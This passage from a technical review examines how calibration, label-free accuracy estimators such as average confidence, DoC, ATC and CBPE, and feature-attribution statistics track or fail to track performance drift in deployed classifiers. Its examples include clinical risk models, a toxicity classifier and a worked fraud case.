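| 2021 | 1.7% | 17.2% | 15.5% | 0.956 |

The figures for false alerts are slightly too low because they are based on the assumption that every patient with sepsis got an alert. False alerts grew by about half from 2018 to 2021, although sepsis did not become more common.

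The study gives no accuracy figures, but they are easy to estimate because the share of sepsis cases the model missed was stable. If the model caught 90% of cases each year, its accuracy at the alert threshold fell from about 89% to about 84%. If it caught 80%, its accuracy fell by almost the same amount.

ECE neither predicted nor reflected this loss of accuracy, probably because the alert threshold was so low. The sepsis model raised an alert at a predicted risk of 2.67%. If 5% of patients were healthy people whose scores rose from 2% to 4%, each would now trigger a false alert. Accuracy would fall by five percentage points, but ECE would rise by only about 0.001 (5% of 0.02).

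The calibration curves would not have given much better warning, because they deviated from the diagonal at higher probabilities, far from the threshold where the extra alerts arose. The kidney-injury model at hospital M also raised more false alerts over the years, but its calibration curve did not change.

Whether the extra alerts did any harm depends on how much a false alert costs. Accuracy counts it as heavily as a missed case, and by that standard a model that never raised an alert would have been best, at about 98%. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used net benefit instead:

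$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false alerts, $N$ is the number of patients and $t$ is the threshold. At a threshold of 2.67%, one missed case counts as much as about 36 false alerts. After adjusting the years to the same disease rate, the researchers found no significant difference in net benefit between any two years.

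The extra alerts may still be harmful. Under the formula, 50 more false alerts per thousand patients are as bad as missing about 1.5 more of the roughly 17 sepsis cases among those patients. A significance test can miss a difference of this size when the disease is rare. The researchers also mention that staff who see too many alerts may stop responding to them, which net benefit doesn't account for.

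It is unclear why the alerts increased. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it was probably because patient records came to contain more observations, but records also grew at hospital H, where the sepsis alert rate stayed between 12.5% and 12.8%.

### The same accuracy with more false positives

The reverse happened with a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. Its accuracy held while its predictions became less useful. The model estimates each patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days, and several offices treat the 10% of patients with the highest scores as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the model's scores for more than five million veterans a year and compared them with what happened. The accuracy figures below come from adding up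 their counts of correct predictions.

| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Actual rate | High-risk patients who had the outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.3% | 89.9% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 18.7% | 89.9% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% | 89.8% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% | 89.9% |

Accuracy stayed the same because false positives rose by as much as missed cases fell. The model always flags a tenth of the patients, so when the outcome became rarer, false positives rose from 8.2% to 8.6% of all patients. Missed cases fell because fewer patients had the outcome.

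The false positives matter because the health service uses the high-risk group to check whether the right patients get palliative care. Among high-risk patients who had a palliative care visit, the share who did not go into hospital or die within 90 days rose from 61% for the 2018 scores to 69% for those from 2020. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the drift since 2016 added 18,288 false positives. AUROC was stable here too, but calibration was poor in the groups with the highest predicted risk.

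In the yearly figures, the average prediction matched the actual rate for the 2016, 2017 and 2018 scores, then exceeded it by 0.8 percentage points for the 2019 scores. The share of high-risk patients who had the outcome fell in the same year, so on this evidence calibration gave no advance warning even of the harm that did occur.

Kolla and colleagues link the drift to the COVID-19 pandemic. This explanation fits the 2020 scores better than the 2019 ones, because the 90 days after a December 2019 score ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only begun to disrupt American hospitals.

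Recalibration would not have fixed the problem either. The usual methods keep patients in the same order, so the same patients would have remained in the top tenth. An operator who recalibrated in response to a calibration alarm would have corrected the probabilities, but all the false positives would have remained.

### When the labels change too

All these comparisons treat the recorded outcomes as correct. Some of the apparent drift may come from changes in how people record them.

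In the German study, the kidney-injury labels came from a fixed rule based on laboratory values, and the calibration curves for kidney injury did not shift at either hospital. The labels for sepsis and delirium came from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge, and the curves for those conditions did shift. To check whether kidney injury looked stable only because it was more common and had more data, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues reduced the amount of data and the rate of injury, and still found no shift. They suspect that coding practice explains the difference but did not test this directly.

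In the Silesian registry, the drift depends on 756 patients, all in the last of the five groups. Their records come from two hospitals and carry an outcome code whose meaning Liberski and colleagues could not confirm. They counted these patients as survivors because other fields in the records suggested they had survived, which seems reasonable. Without these patients, the death rate in the last group would be about 48% instead of 40.5%. The model would then have underestimated the risk instead of overestimating it, unless it had given these patients an average risk below about 26%.

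The Lending Club data include only loans with a final outcome and omit each loan's intended length. Because defaults become known sooner than repayments, defaults may be overrepresented among the recent loans. Shoeibi and colleagues could not determine how much of the rise from 15.6% to 23.3% was real.

A model in use can also change the outcomes it predicts. If doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent some deaths, its predictions will look too high afterwards, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. A calibration alarm would then be false, and an operator who responded by lowering the scores might withdraw treatment from the patients it had helped.

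### Did accuracy fall afterwards?

The records show that calibration often changes while ranking stays stable, sometimes for a decade. Van Calster and colleagues regard this as the typical pattern when a medical model is used in a new period or place. The records seldom show that accuracy then fell, partly because most of the researchers weren't looking for a fall. They usually tracked AUROC, which can stay flat while accuracy drops by five points, as probably happened for sepsis at hospital M. Some compared only two periods, so they couldn't tell which measure changed first.

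Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed four models for predicting deaths in hospital over two and a half years, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models remained effective for more than a year and then slowly got worse. The study tracked accuracy, AUROC, precision and recall, which don't show whether calibration had changed first.

*Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tracked calibration alongside other measures in UK heart surgery data from 2012 to 2019. Guan and colleagues report that the models got worse over time. According to a reviewer's summary in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models”*, the main measure was the geometric mean of five others, including ECE and AUROC. A fall in this combined score doesn't show which of the five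 worsened first.

Du and colleagues claim that calibration changed before accuracy in their retrained language models. However, the paper gives two first-round accuracy figures, 23.8% and 19.3%, for the same model, test and share of self-generated data, and the claim depends on which is right. The 19.3% figure appears in three of the paper's tables.

They also report that the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 5 to 11 percentage points in that round, which fits the lower figure well. If accuracy had fallen from 24.1% to 19.3% and confidence had not changed, the gap would have grown to 9.8 points. The loss of accuracy itself could therefore account for most of the supposed early warning.

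Du and colleagues also write that ECE rises two to three generations before accuracy drops. None of their experiments went beyond three rounds of retraining, and in their main example accuracy fell only one round after ECE rose.

Their figure of 91% precision for predicting a loss of accuracy from a 50% rise in ECE is based on only some of the roughly 300 training runs in the study, because testing a prediction about the next round requires a next round. Only about 60 runs were part of experiments that continued past the first round. These experiments covered two tasks, with self-generated data making up 20% to 40% of the training set. In the example the paper reports in full, accuracy fell in every round. If that was common, an alarm that went off every round would also have had high precision.

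## Estimating accuracy from confidence when labels are missing

When the bank's first filter began sending the classifier more ambiguous payments, the classifier's accuracy and average confidence both fell from 80% to 74%. Several methods use this link to estimate accuracy from confidence alone.

Confidence-based methods estimate the accuracy of predictions the model has just made, so even a perfect estimate falls only when accuracy does, giving a lead time of roughly zero. A lender who waits a year for labels could still use such an estimate to detect the drop a year sooner than with labels alone.

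### Four methods and five payments

Suppose the bank's classifier scores five new payments and labels those above 0.5 as fraud.

| Payment | Score | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Fraud | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80 | Fraud | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | Fraud | 0.60 |
| D | 0.30 | Genuine | 0.70 |
| E | 0.10 | Genuine | 0.90 |

The simplest method, average confidence, takes the mean of the last column. With $s_i$ for the confidence of prediction $i$,

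$$\hat a_{\mathrm{AC}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i=\frac{3.95}{5}=0.79.$$

Other methods also use the validation data, for which the bank has labels. Suppose the classifier was right on 85% of those payments, with an average confidence of 88%. Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the old accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

$$\hat a_{\mathrm{DoC}}=a_{\mathrm{val}}-(\bar s_{\mathrm{val}}-\bar s_{\mathrm{new}})=0.85-(0.88-0.79)=0.76.$$

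This amounts to subtracting the classifier's old overconfidence, three points, from its new average confidence. The result is a better estimate of accuracy than average confidence alone if the classifier is still overconfident by more than 1.5 points, and a worse one if it has become underconfident. A more elaborate version trains a regression on artificially distorted data to learn how accuracy changes with confidence.

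Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). The method sets a threshold $t$ so that the share of validation predictions with confidence above $t$ equals the validation accuracy. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new predictions with confidence above $t$. If 85% of the bank's validation predictions had confidence above 0.65, matching its validation accuracy, the threshold is 0.65. Four of the five new payments exceed it, so the estimate is 80%. The estimate changes only when confidence crosses the threshold, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.70 would not affect it.

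Accuracy says little when fraud is rare, and the bank may care more about how many of its fraud alerts are right. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, present confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which estimates all four cells of the confusion matrix, the table of right and wrong predictions for each class. If $p_i$ is the score for fraud, the expected counts are

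$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TP}&=\sum_{\text{called fraud}}p_i=2.35, & \mathrm{FP}&=\sum_{\text{called fraud}}(1-p_i)=0.65,\\
\mathrm{FN}&=\sum_{\text{called genuine}}p_i=0.40, & \mathrm{TN}&=\sum_{\text{called genuine}}(1-p_i)=1.60.
\end{aligned}$$

The estimated accuracy is $(2.35+1.60)/5$, or 0.79 again, because CBPE and average confidence always agree on accuracy. With CBPE, the bank can also estimate precision, the share of fraud alerts that are right, as $2.35/3=0.78$, and recall (also called sensitivity) as $2.35/2.75=0.85$. The recall figure is approximate because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. The exact expected value is 0.88, but with 100 predictions the difference is typically below 0.001.

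NannyML, an open-source monitoring library, includes CBPE, and some monitoring systems combine it with feature attributions.

### The calibration assumption and its interval

Kivimäki and colleagues prove that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the model is perfectly calibrated on the new data:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{confidence}=s)=s\quad\text{for every } s.$$

If a classifier is calibrated on the new data, the fraction of correct predictions at each confidence level equals that confidence. Averaging over all the new predictions then shows that accuracy equals average confidence. Calibration on the validation data is not enough, because the condition must hold on the data the model receives now.

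Under the same assumption, each prediction has probability $s_i$ of being correct. If the predictions' errors are independent, the number of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution with variance $\sum s_i(1-s_i)$. For the five payments, the chance that all five predictions are correct is 29%, and the chance that exactly four are is 43%. A 95% interval for accuracy runs from 40% (two correct) to 100% (all five). For 500 payments in the same proportions, the interval narrows to 79% plus or minus 3.4 points. In simulations with calibrated scores, about 95% of these intervals contained the actual accuracy, even for batches of 100 predictions.

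The interval accounts only for chance variation, though. It is calculated as if the scores were true probabilities, so it stays just as narrow when the model is badly miscalibrated.

### Why the estimate can't check itself

If an operator uses average confidence to estimate accuracy on a large batch, the error is the average confidence minus the accuracy, which is also the model's net miscalibration. Its size can't exceed the confidence version of ECE, which adds up the same gaps bin by bin without letting positive and negative gaps cancel. The operator therefore can't know how wrong the accuracy estimate is without knowing how miscalibrated the model is.

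ECE compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. If an operator has no labels and uses the bin's average confidence as the accuracy estimate, the calculation is circular. Every gap is zero, so the model looks perfectly calibrated regardless of its true accuracy.

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that a perfect method for calibrating a model under shift, estimating the share of positives, or predicting accuracy would also solve the other two problems. So checking calibration without labels doesn't avoid the problem of estimating accuracy, and it needs an assumption of its own, such as the pure label shift that Popordanoska and colleagues assume.

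CBPE can estimate accuracy correctly and still get other metrics wrong. When the share of fraud among the bank's payments fell from 50% to 30%, average confidence and accuracy both stayed at 80%. But CBPE would have estimated the precision of the fraud alerts at 79%, when it was actually 63%. Its estimates of precision and recall require the scores to match the actual rate of fraud, which is the stricter kind of calibration.

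### How the estimators compare

Kivimäki and colleagues tested average confidence, DoC and ATC on artificial data in which the share of hard cases rose from 20% to 60% while the relation between inputs and labels stayed the same. They calibrated seven kinds of model on data from before the shift and then estimated accuracy in batches of 500.

Average confidence estimated accuracy much better for some models than for others. In the harder of two setups, where circles separated the classes, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.0% for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The estimate was off by only 1.0 point at the end. The accuracy of logistic regression fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, but the estimate was still about 79%, which was 26.8 points too high.

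Logistic regression can only separate classes with a straight line, which didn't work on this data. Its accuracy equaled the share of negative cases at every step, so it was evidently predicting "negative" for almost every case. On the old data, where 80% of cases were negative, a constant confidence of 80% was almost perfectly calibrated. When positives rose to 48%, accuracy fell to 52%, but the model's scores could not reflect the change. A model can therefore pass a calibration test before deployment and still give an accuracy estimate that barely changes when accuracy falls sharply.

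*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with neural networks for images. It uses 197 shifts. Most are artificial corruptions of small photographs, and seven are collections of skin-lesion images from other institutions. The table gives each accuracy estimate's average error in percentage points.

| Estimator | Artificial data, straight boundary | Artificial data, circular boundary | Images |
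|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 1.3 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| DoC | 1.6 | 4.3 | 10.4 |
| ATC | 4.9 | 12.6 | 4.4 |

Average confidence uses calibrated scores on both the artificial data and the images, while the other two estimators use them only on the artificial data. The image figures also appear to average over four ways of measuring confidence. Even so, the ranking reverses, with ATC worst on the artificial data and best on images. An operator can't choose an estimator from a published ranking without checking that the models and shifts are similar to their own.

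Li and colleagues trained their networks on data in which some classes were far more common than others. Such networks tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones, and a single correction can't fix both. Using a separate correction for each predicted class, and applying temperature scaling before ATC, reduced the error in estimated accuracy to 2.9 points. The estimates were still poor under a large label shift. When the test data contained only the two rarest of ten classes, the average error was 27.0 points with the ordinary methods and 21.7 with the class-specific ones.

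Results on real tabular data are mixed. In their CBPE paper, Kivimäki and colleagues trained XGBoost models on eight public datasets and tested them on familiar data and on data from a shifted population.

| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, shifted data | Fall | Error of estimate after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 94.2% | 58.6% | 35.6 | 31.6 |
| College Scorecard | 95.7% | 87.9% | 7.8 | 0.05 |
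| Hypertension | 67.0% | 60.4% | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.3% | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Hospital Readmission | 66.6% | 62.5% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Food Stamps | 84.9% | 82.6% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Income | 83.1% | 81.3% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Unemployment | 97.3% | 96.2% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The estimation error was smaller than the fall in accuracy for all eight datasets, which Kivimäki and colleagues call the minimum for a usable estimator. But for five of them it was at least two thirds of the fall. For ASSISTments, the estimate must have been too high, because an underestimate with the same error would put average confidence below 50%, which is impossible for a two-class model with a threshold of 0.5. The estimated accuracy was therefore about 90%, a loss of only four points when the real loss was almost 36. For College Scorecard, the estimated loss was nearly the same as the real loss.

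For hospital images, too, the error in estimated accuracy depends on the shift. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested models that detect three conditions in chest X-rays. Accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 points on average for new images from the same dataset, and by about 5 points for images from other datasets.

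They then changed one thing at a time. In one test, they trained a model on images where two white bars usually accompanied the disease, then tested it on more and more images where the bars were misleading. The estimates fell as performance fell, but by less. In another, they varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs, originally 38%, from 5% to 95%. The estimates became less accurate as the share moved away from 38%, and no method handled this well.

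One response is to update the calibration as the inputs change. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PAPE, which beat the alternatives in tests on more than 900 combinations of models and US census datasets. PAPE is for covariate shift, so if the relation between inputs and labels changes, the updated calibration will be wrong too.

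### A toxicity classifier that stayed confident

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that detect toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. Updating the language model changes the embeddings, but a company may keep the old classifier. Sahoo and colleagues trained logistic regression on embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic, and then distorted the embeddings of the test comments to imitate such updates.

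Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about as good as guessing, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues call this a silent failure and write that it defeats standard monitoring. They explain that a linear classifier's confidence depends on how far an embedding lies from the boundary between the classes. Random noise pushes embeddings across that boundary without necessarily leaving them close to it.

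An operator who tracked average confidence would have noticed the failure. A two-class model's confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.25. The standard error of the average over the 2,000 test comments is therefore at most 0.56 percentage points, and a 12-point fall is more than 20 times that. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives some support from image classifiers. An alarm based on the highest class probability, with its threshold set on some kinds of image corruption, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 on other kinds (chance is 0.5).

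But as an estimate of accuracy, the 73% confidence is 21 points too high. Sahoo and colleagues don't report the accuracy before the drift, but it was probably around 77% to 82%, given the initial AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. Accuracy would then have fallen by 25 to 30 points, while confidence fell by 12. An operator who saw the alarm might have concluded that the comments had become only somewhat harder to classify.

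Confidence gave no early warning either. AUROC was already 0.50 at the first noise level in the main experiment, so no earlier reading could have shown confidence changing first. The researchers also tested smaller amounts of noise, which lowered AUROC by less than 5%, but they report no confidence figures for those tests.

Some of the other figures are inconsistent. ECE rises from 1.2% to 22.6% in the text, but from 6.1% to 26.9% in a figure caption. Either final value is possible, since ECE must be at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 21 points. The caption's starting value seems more plausible, because an average confidence of 85% with an accuracy of 77% to 82% would leave a gap of three to eight points. The paper also reports that 72% of errors had a confidence above 0.8 and that these errors made up 38.4% of all test comments, but with an accuracy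 of 51.7% they would make up only 34.8%.

### How small was the drift?

Sahoo and colleagues describe the drift that broke the classifier as tiny, about 2% of an embedding's length or a turn of one degree. Their formulas don't support this for the random noise. They scale every embedding to a length of 1, then add independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.02$ to each of its 896 coordinates. The typical length of the noise is

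$$\sigma\sqrt{d}=0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx0.6,$$

or 60% of the embedding's length. It turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. Their own explanation of the failure uses the same quantity, since it divides the signal by $896\times0.02^2=0.36$, which is the square of 0.6. At the largest setting, 0.15, the noise is about 4.5 times as long as the embedding. It is hardly surprising that a classifier fails on inputs that are mostly noise.

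The description does fit another kind of drift they tested, in which they added the same vector, with a total length of 0.02, to every embedding. This turns an embedding by about one degree. But in a linear classifier it also adds almost the same amount to every score, which should leave the ranking nearly unchanged. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report that AUROC fell to about chance under all their kinds of drift, and don't explain how a shared shift could have this effect.

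The experiment shows that a classifier can be wrong about half the time and still give confident predictions, but not that a small update to a language model would cause this. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble a real update, and they list the size of real drift as an open question.

### Concept drift leaves no trace

The toxicity classifier's confidence at least moved when its inputs changed. In Solozobov's Lending Club test, flipping labels alone left all four monitors unchanged, but the test also included input changes. In one version of the data, Solozobov added increasing amounts of noise to three financial features, including income and debt-to-income ratio. Another version had the same noise, plus up to 20% of the loan-default labels flipped.

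Two of the monitors used the population stability index (PSI), which sorts old and new values into ranges and compares the shares $p_k$ and $q_k$ that fall in each range:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_k(q_k-p_k)\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The others used prediction entropy and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of confidence. These were the readings for loans from 2013.

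| Measure | Original data | Noise in inputs | Noise and flipped labels | Flipped labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI of scores | 1.029 | 1.211 | 1.211 | 1.029 |
| PSI of features | 1.890 | 1.944 | 1.944 | 1.890 |
| Prediction entropy | 0.765 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.765 |
| KS of confidence | 0.406 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.406 |

Noise in the inputs changed all four measures, but entropy and the confidence measure both fell, so by those two measures the loans looked more normal after Solozobov corrupted them. This is probably because the model was a logistic regression, and noise pushes some of a linear model's scores toward the extremes, where the model is more confident.

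An operator would also have had trouble noticing the noise, because the monitors were already in alarm in most years without it. The noise raised the combined alert level only in 2011. In other years, seeing the difference requires comparing the corrupted data with the original, which an operator can't do.

Flipping the labels did not change any of the measures in any year, because each measure depends only on the inputs and the fixed model. Solozobov therefore presents the result as a check that no labels leaked into the monitors, not as a finding about credit data.

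The same argument covers average confidence, DoC, ATC and CBPE. They use old labels to set a correction or a threshold, but only scores from the new data. If a model is right on 84% of loans and a random quarter of the labels flip, its accuracy becomes

$$0.84\times0.75+0.16\times0.25=0.67,$$

a loss of 17 points that none of the four estimates would show. Nor would a better estimator help, since it would receive the same data either way. Monitors that try to ignore harmless shifts have the same blind spot if they work without new labels.

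Only new labels can reveal such a change, and how soon they become available depends on the field. A moderation team could label 50 comments by hand after each language model update, which would usually be enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 52%. A lender can't do the same, because the labels for this month's loans don't exist yet.

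## How feature attributions can change before predictions do

A classifier's feature attributions can change even when all its scores stay the same. This is the main reason to expect them to give an earlier warning than average confidence, which depends only on the scores and so can't change until the scores do.

### Shapley values

For a model with one input, like the invented lender's, an attribution is simply the score minus the average score. With several inputs, the contribution of one depends on which others the model already has. Shapley values, which come from game theory, therefore average over every order. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, give the formula for feature $j$ of a model with $p$ features:

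$$\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and $v(T)$ is the model's average output when the features in $T$ have this case's values and the others vary as they do in reference data. The bracketed term is the change in this average when feature $j$ is added to $T$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $T$ come before $j$.

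Shapley values have a property called efficiency, which means that they add up to the prediction minus a baseline:

$$\sum_{j}\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The baseline $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ is the model's average output on the reference data.

Programs differ in how they fill in the features outside $T$. The doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) describes two variants. The interventional variant draws the missing features from the reference data without regard to the known ones, while the observational variant draws only values that fit the known ones. A feature that the model does not use always gets an attribution of zero in the interventional variant, but it can get a nonzero attribution in the observational variant if it is correlated with a feature that the model uses.

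### The same predictions with different attributions

If a model gives two cases different scores, their attributions add up to different totals, so at least one attribution must differ. Mougan and colleagues state this as a proposition. A change in the distribution of scores therefore always comes with a change in the distribution of attributions.

Attributions can change while the distribution of predictions stays the same, because different attributions can have the same total. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, a model adds two features, $f(x)=x_1+x_2$. At first $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. Then the two features swap ranges. The predictions keep the same distribution, which runs from 1 to 3 and peaks at 2. (The paper calls this distribution uniform, but it is triangular.) The attributions are $x_1-0.5$ and $x_2-1.5$. Before the swap, both lie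 between −0.5 and 0.5. After it, the first lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between −1.5 and −0.5.

The change is visible only if the operator keeps the old baseline. If the operator recomputes the averages from the new data, the attributions become $x_1-1.5$ and $x_2-0.5$, which lie between −0.5 and 0.5 again.

The swap is also harmless if the true outcome is still the sum of the two features, because the model is then as accurate as before. The change in attributions is an early warning only if a loss of accuracy follows.

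### A fallback that hides the first loss

Szandala and Raczkowski explain that feature attributions can change before predictions do when a model has a "plan B", a second pattern that is enough for the right prediction. Suppose a bank's classifier labels a payment as fraud if it comes from an unfamiliar device (sign A) or goes to a newly opened account (sign B). The output is 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine, and the baseline is a payment with neither sign.

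When a payment has both signs, they can be added in two orders. Whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each sign gets an average attribution of 1/2. If a fraudster hides A, the classifier still labels the payment as fraud, but B now raises the output from 0 to 1 in either order, so B's attribution rises to 1 and A's falls to 0.

Suppose 30% of payments are fraudulent. At first, all fraudulent payments have both signs, and no genuine payment has either. Fraudsters learn to imitate the customer's device, and the share of fraud with sign A falls by 20 percentage points a month. In month 8, they also begin to use older accounts. The table shows attributions averaged over the payments that the classifier labels as fraud.

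| Month | Fraud with sign A | Fraud with sign B | Attribution of A | Attribution of B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 100% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 90% | 0 | 1 | 97% |
| 9 | 0% | 80% | 0 | 1 | 94% |

An alarm set at a change of 0.2 goes off in month 2, six months before accuracy has fallen by three points. This lead is the time the classifier spends relying on B. Average confidence is 100% in every row and calibration error is zero until month 8, so neither would give any warning.

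The attributions have stopped changing by the time accuracy falls, so a monitor that compared each month with the previous month, instead of with month 0, would show no change in months 8 and 9.

If the fraudsters never learned to use older accounts, the first four rows would be the same and the alarm in month 2 would be false. The bank can learn from the attributions that the classifier has lost its reserve, but not whether B will disappear too.

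Few real classifiers are so little affected by losing one sign. A logistic regression adds up the evidence, so a payment with one sign would usually score lower than one with two. Confidence could then begin to fall when the attributions begin to change, and attributions would lose much of their advantage over confidence.

Attributions don't change before the inputs do, either. A simple count of payments from unfamiliar devices would also have fallen from the first month. Attributions are useful because they filter out changes in features that the model doesn't use. Mougan and colleagues tested this by shifting a feature unrelated to the outcome, and neither the attributions nor the predictions changed.

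### When there is no lead

If the classifier had learned only sign A, its accuracy would have started to fall in the first month, together with A's attribution. Szandala and Raczkowski suggest checking before deployment whether a classifier can fall back on another pattern, by deleting one pattern from the old labelled data and measuring how much accuracy remains. This requires guessing which pattern will disappear. In their tests on graphs, when models did poorly on this check, their attributions typically did not change before accuracy fell.

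The type of model may matter too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) derives how unevenly models split attribution between two equally informative features with correlation $\rho$. In gradient-boosted trees, the larger attribution is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the smaller, or more than five times at a correlation of 0.9. Lasso, a form of regression that can drop redundant features, gives one feature zero attribution, so the ratio is infinite. Random forests split attribution almost evenly. Two equally accurate models trained on the same data could therefore differ in whether they can fall back on a second feature.

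Attributions also give no early warning when the change is sudden. If the fraudsters hid both signs in the same month, attributions and accuracy would change together, and even a perfect monitor could detect the change only as it happened.

Finally, accuracy can fall because of changes that attributions don't track. Concept drift is the clearest case, as Mougan and colleagues also point out, because a fixed model's attributions don't depend on the labels.

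### How to measure attribution drift

Attributions are numbers for single cases, so a monitor has to summarize thousands of them. Many monitors first average the absolute attributions of each feature and rank the features by the result. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, compare the $k$ highest-ranked features before and after a change in two ways:

$$J=\frac{|a\cap b|}{|a\cup b|},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[a_i=b_i]$$

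The overlap $J$ (Jaccard similarity) is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. The rank agreement $\alpha$ is the share of positions that hold the same feature in both lists. If the top two of five features trade places, the overlap is still 1 but the rank agreement drops to 0.6. If a new feature replaces one of the five, the overlap drops to 0.67.

*Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021), a paper on Amazon's tool for explaining models, uses normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more weight to the top of the list:

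$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $f_i$ and $f'_i$ are the features in position $i$ of the old and new rankings, and $a$ is a feature's old importance. An NDCG of 1 means that the ranking has not changed, and a value below 0.90 triggers an alert. Suppose four features have old importances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. NDCG falls to 0.95 if the most important feature drops to second place, 0.91 if it drops to third and 0.89 if it drops to last, so only the drop to last place triggers an alert.

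Other statistics use the sizes of the attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions, and a monitor can compute the same distance between two lists of average attributions. The KS statistic, which Solozobov applied to confidence, can also compare the distributions of one feature's old and new attributions. Mougan and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old attributions from new ones. If its AUROC on held-out cases is close to 0.5, the two sets look alike, and a higher value means they differ.

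The bank's two signs show how much the choice matters. The table compares month 5 with a scenario in which the fraudsters hide each sign independently in 30% of fraudulent payments. In that scenario, 9% of fraud has neither sign, so the classifier misses it. All the statistics are for payments that the classifier flags as fraud.

| | No change | A hidden in all fraud | Each sign hidden in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
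| NDCG | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between average attributions | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| KS statistic for sign A | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |
| AUROC of the best possible classifier | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Fall in accuracy, in points | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |

NDCG stays at 1 in both scenarios because the two signs were equally important at the start, so their order doesn't affect it. The average attributions stay at 0.5 in the last column because as many payments lose A as lose B. The second classifier can detect both changes unless it is a logistic regression, the type Mougan and colleagues used in their main experiments. In the last column, some payments now have attributions of 0 and 1, and just as many have 1 and 0. These two groups lie on opposite sides of the old value, so a straight line can't separate both of them from it.

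Rankings also proved unreliable when Zafar and colleagues added noise to five datasets and explained the models with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees. On synthetic data, the AUROC of a random forest fell from 94.7% to 84.6%, but the top five features and their order did not change. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, a different kind of noise lowered the AUROC only from 70.8% to 70.7%, but just one of the top three features kept its position. Zafar and colleagues attribute these results to TreeSHAP explaining one case at a time. A simpler explanation for the first result is that the noise increased all the important attributions by a similar factor, which would leave their order unchanged.

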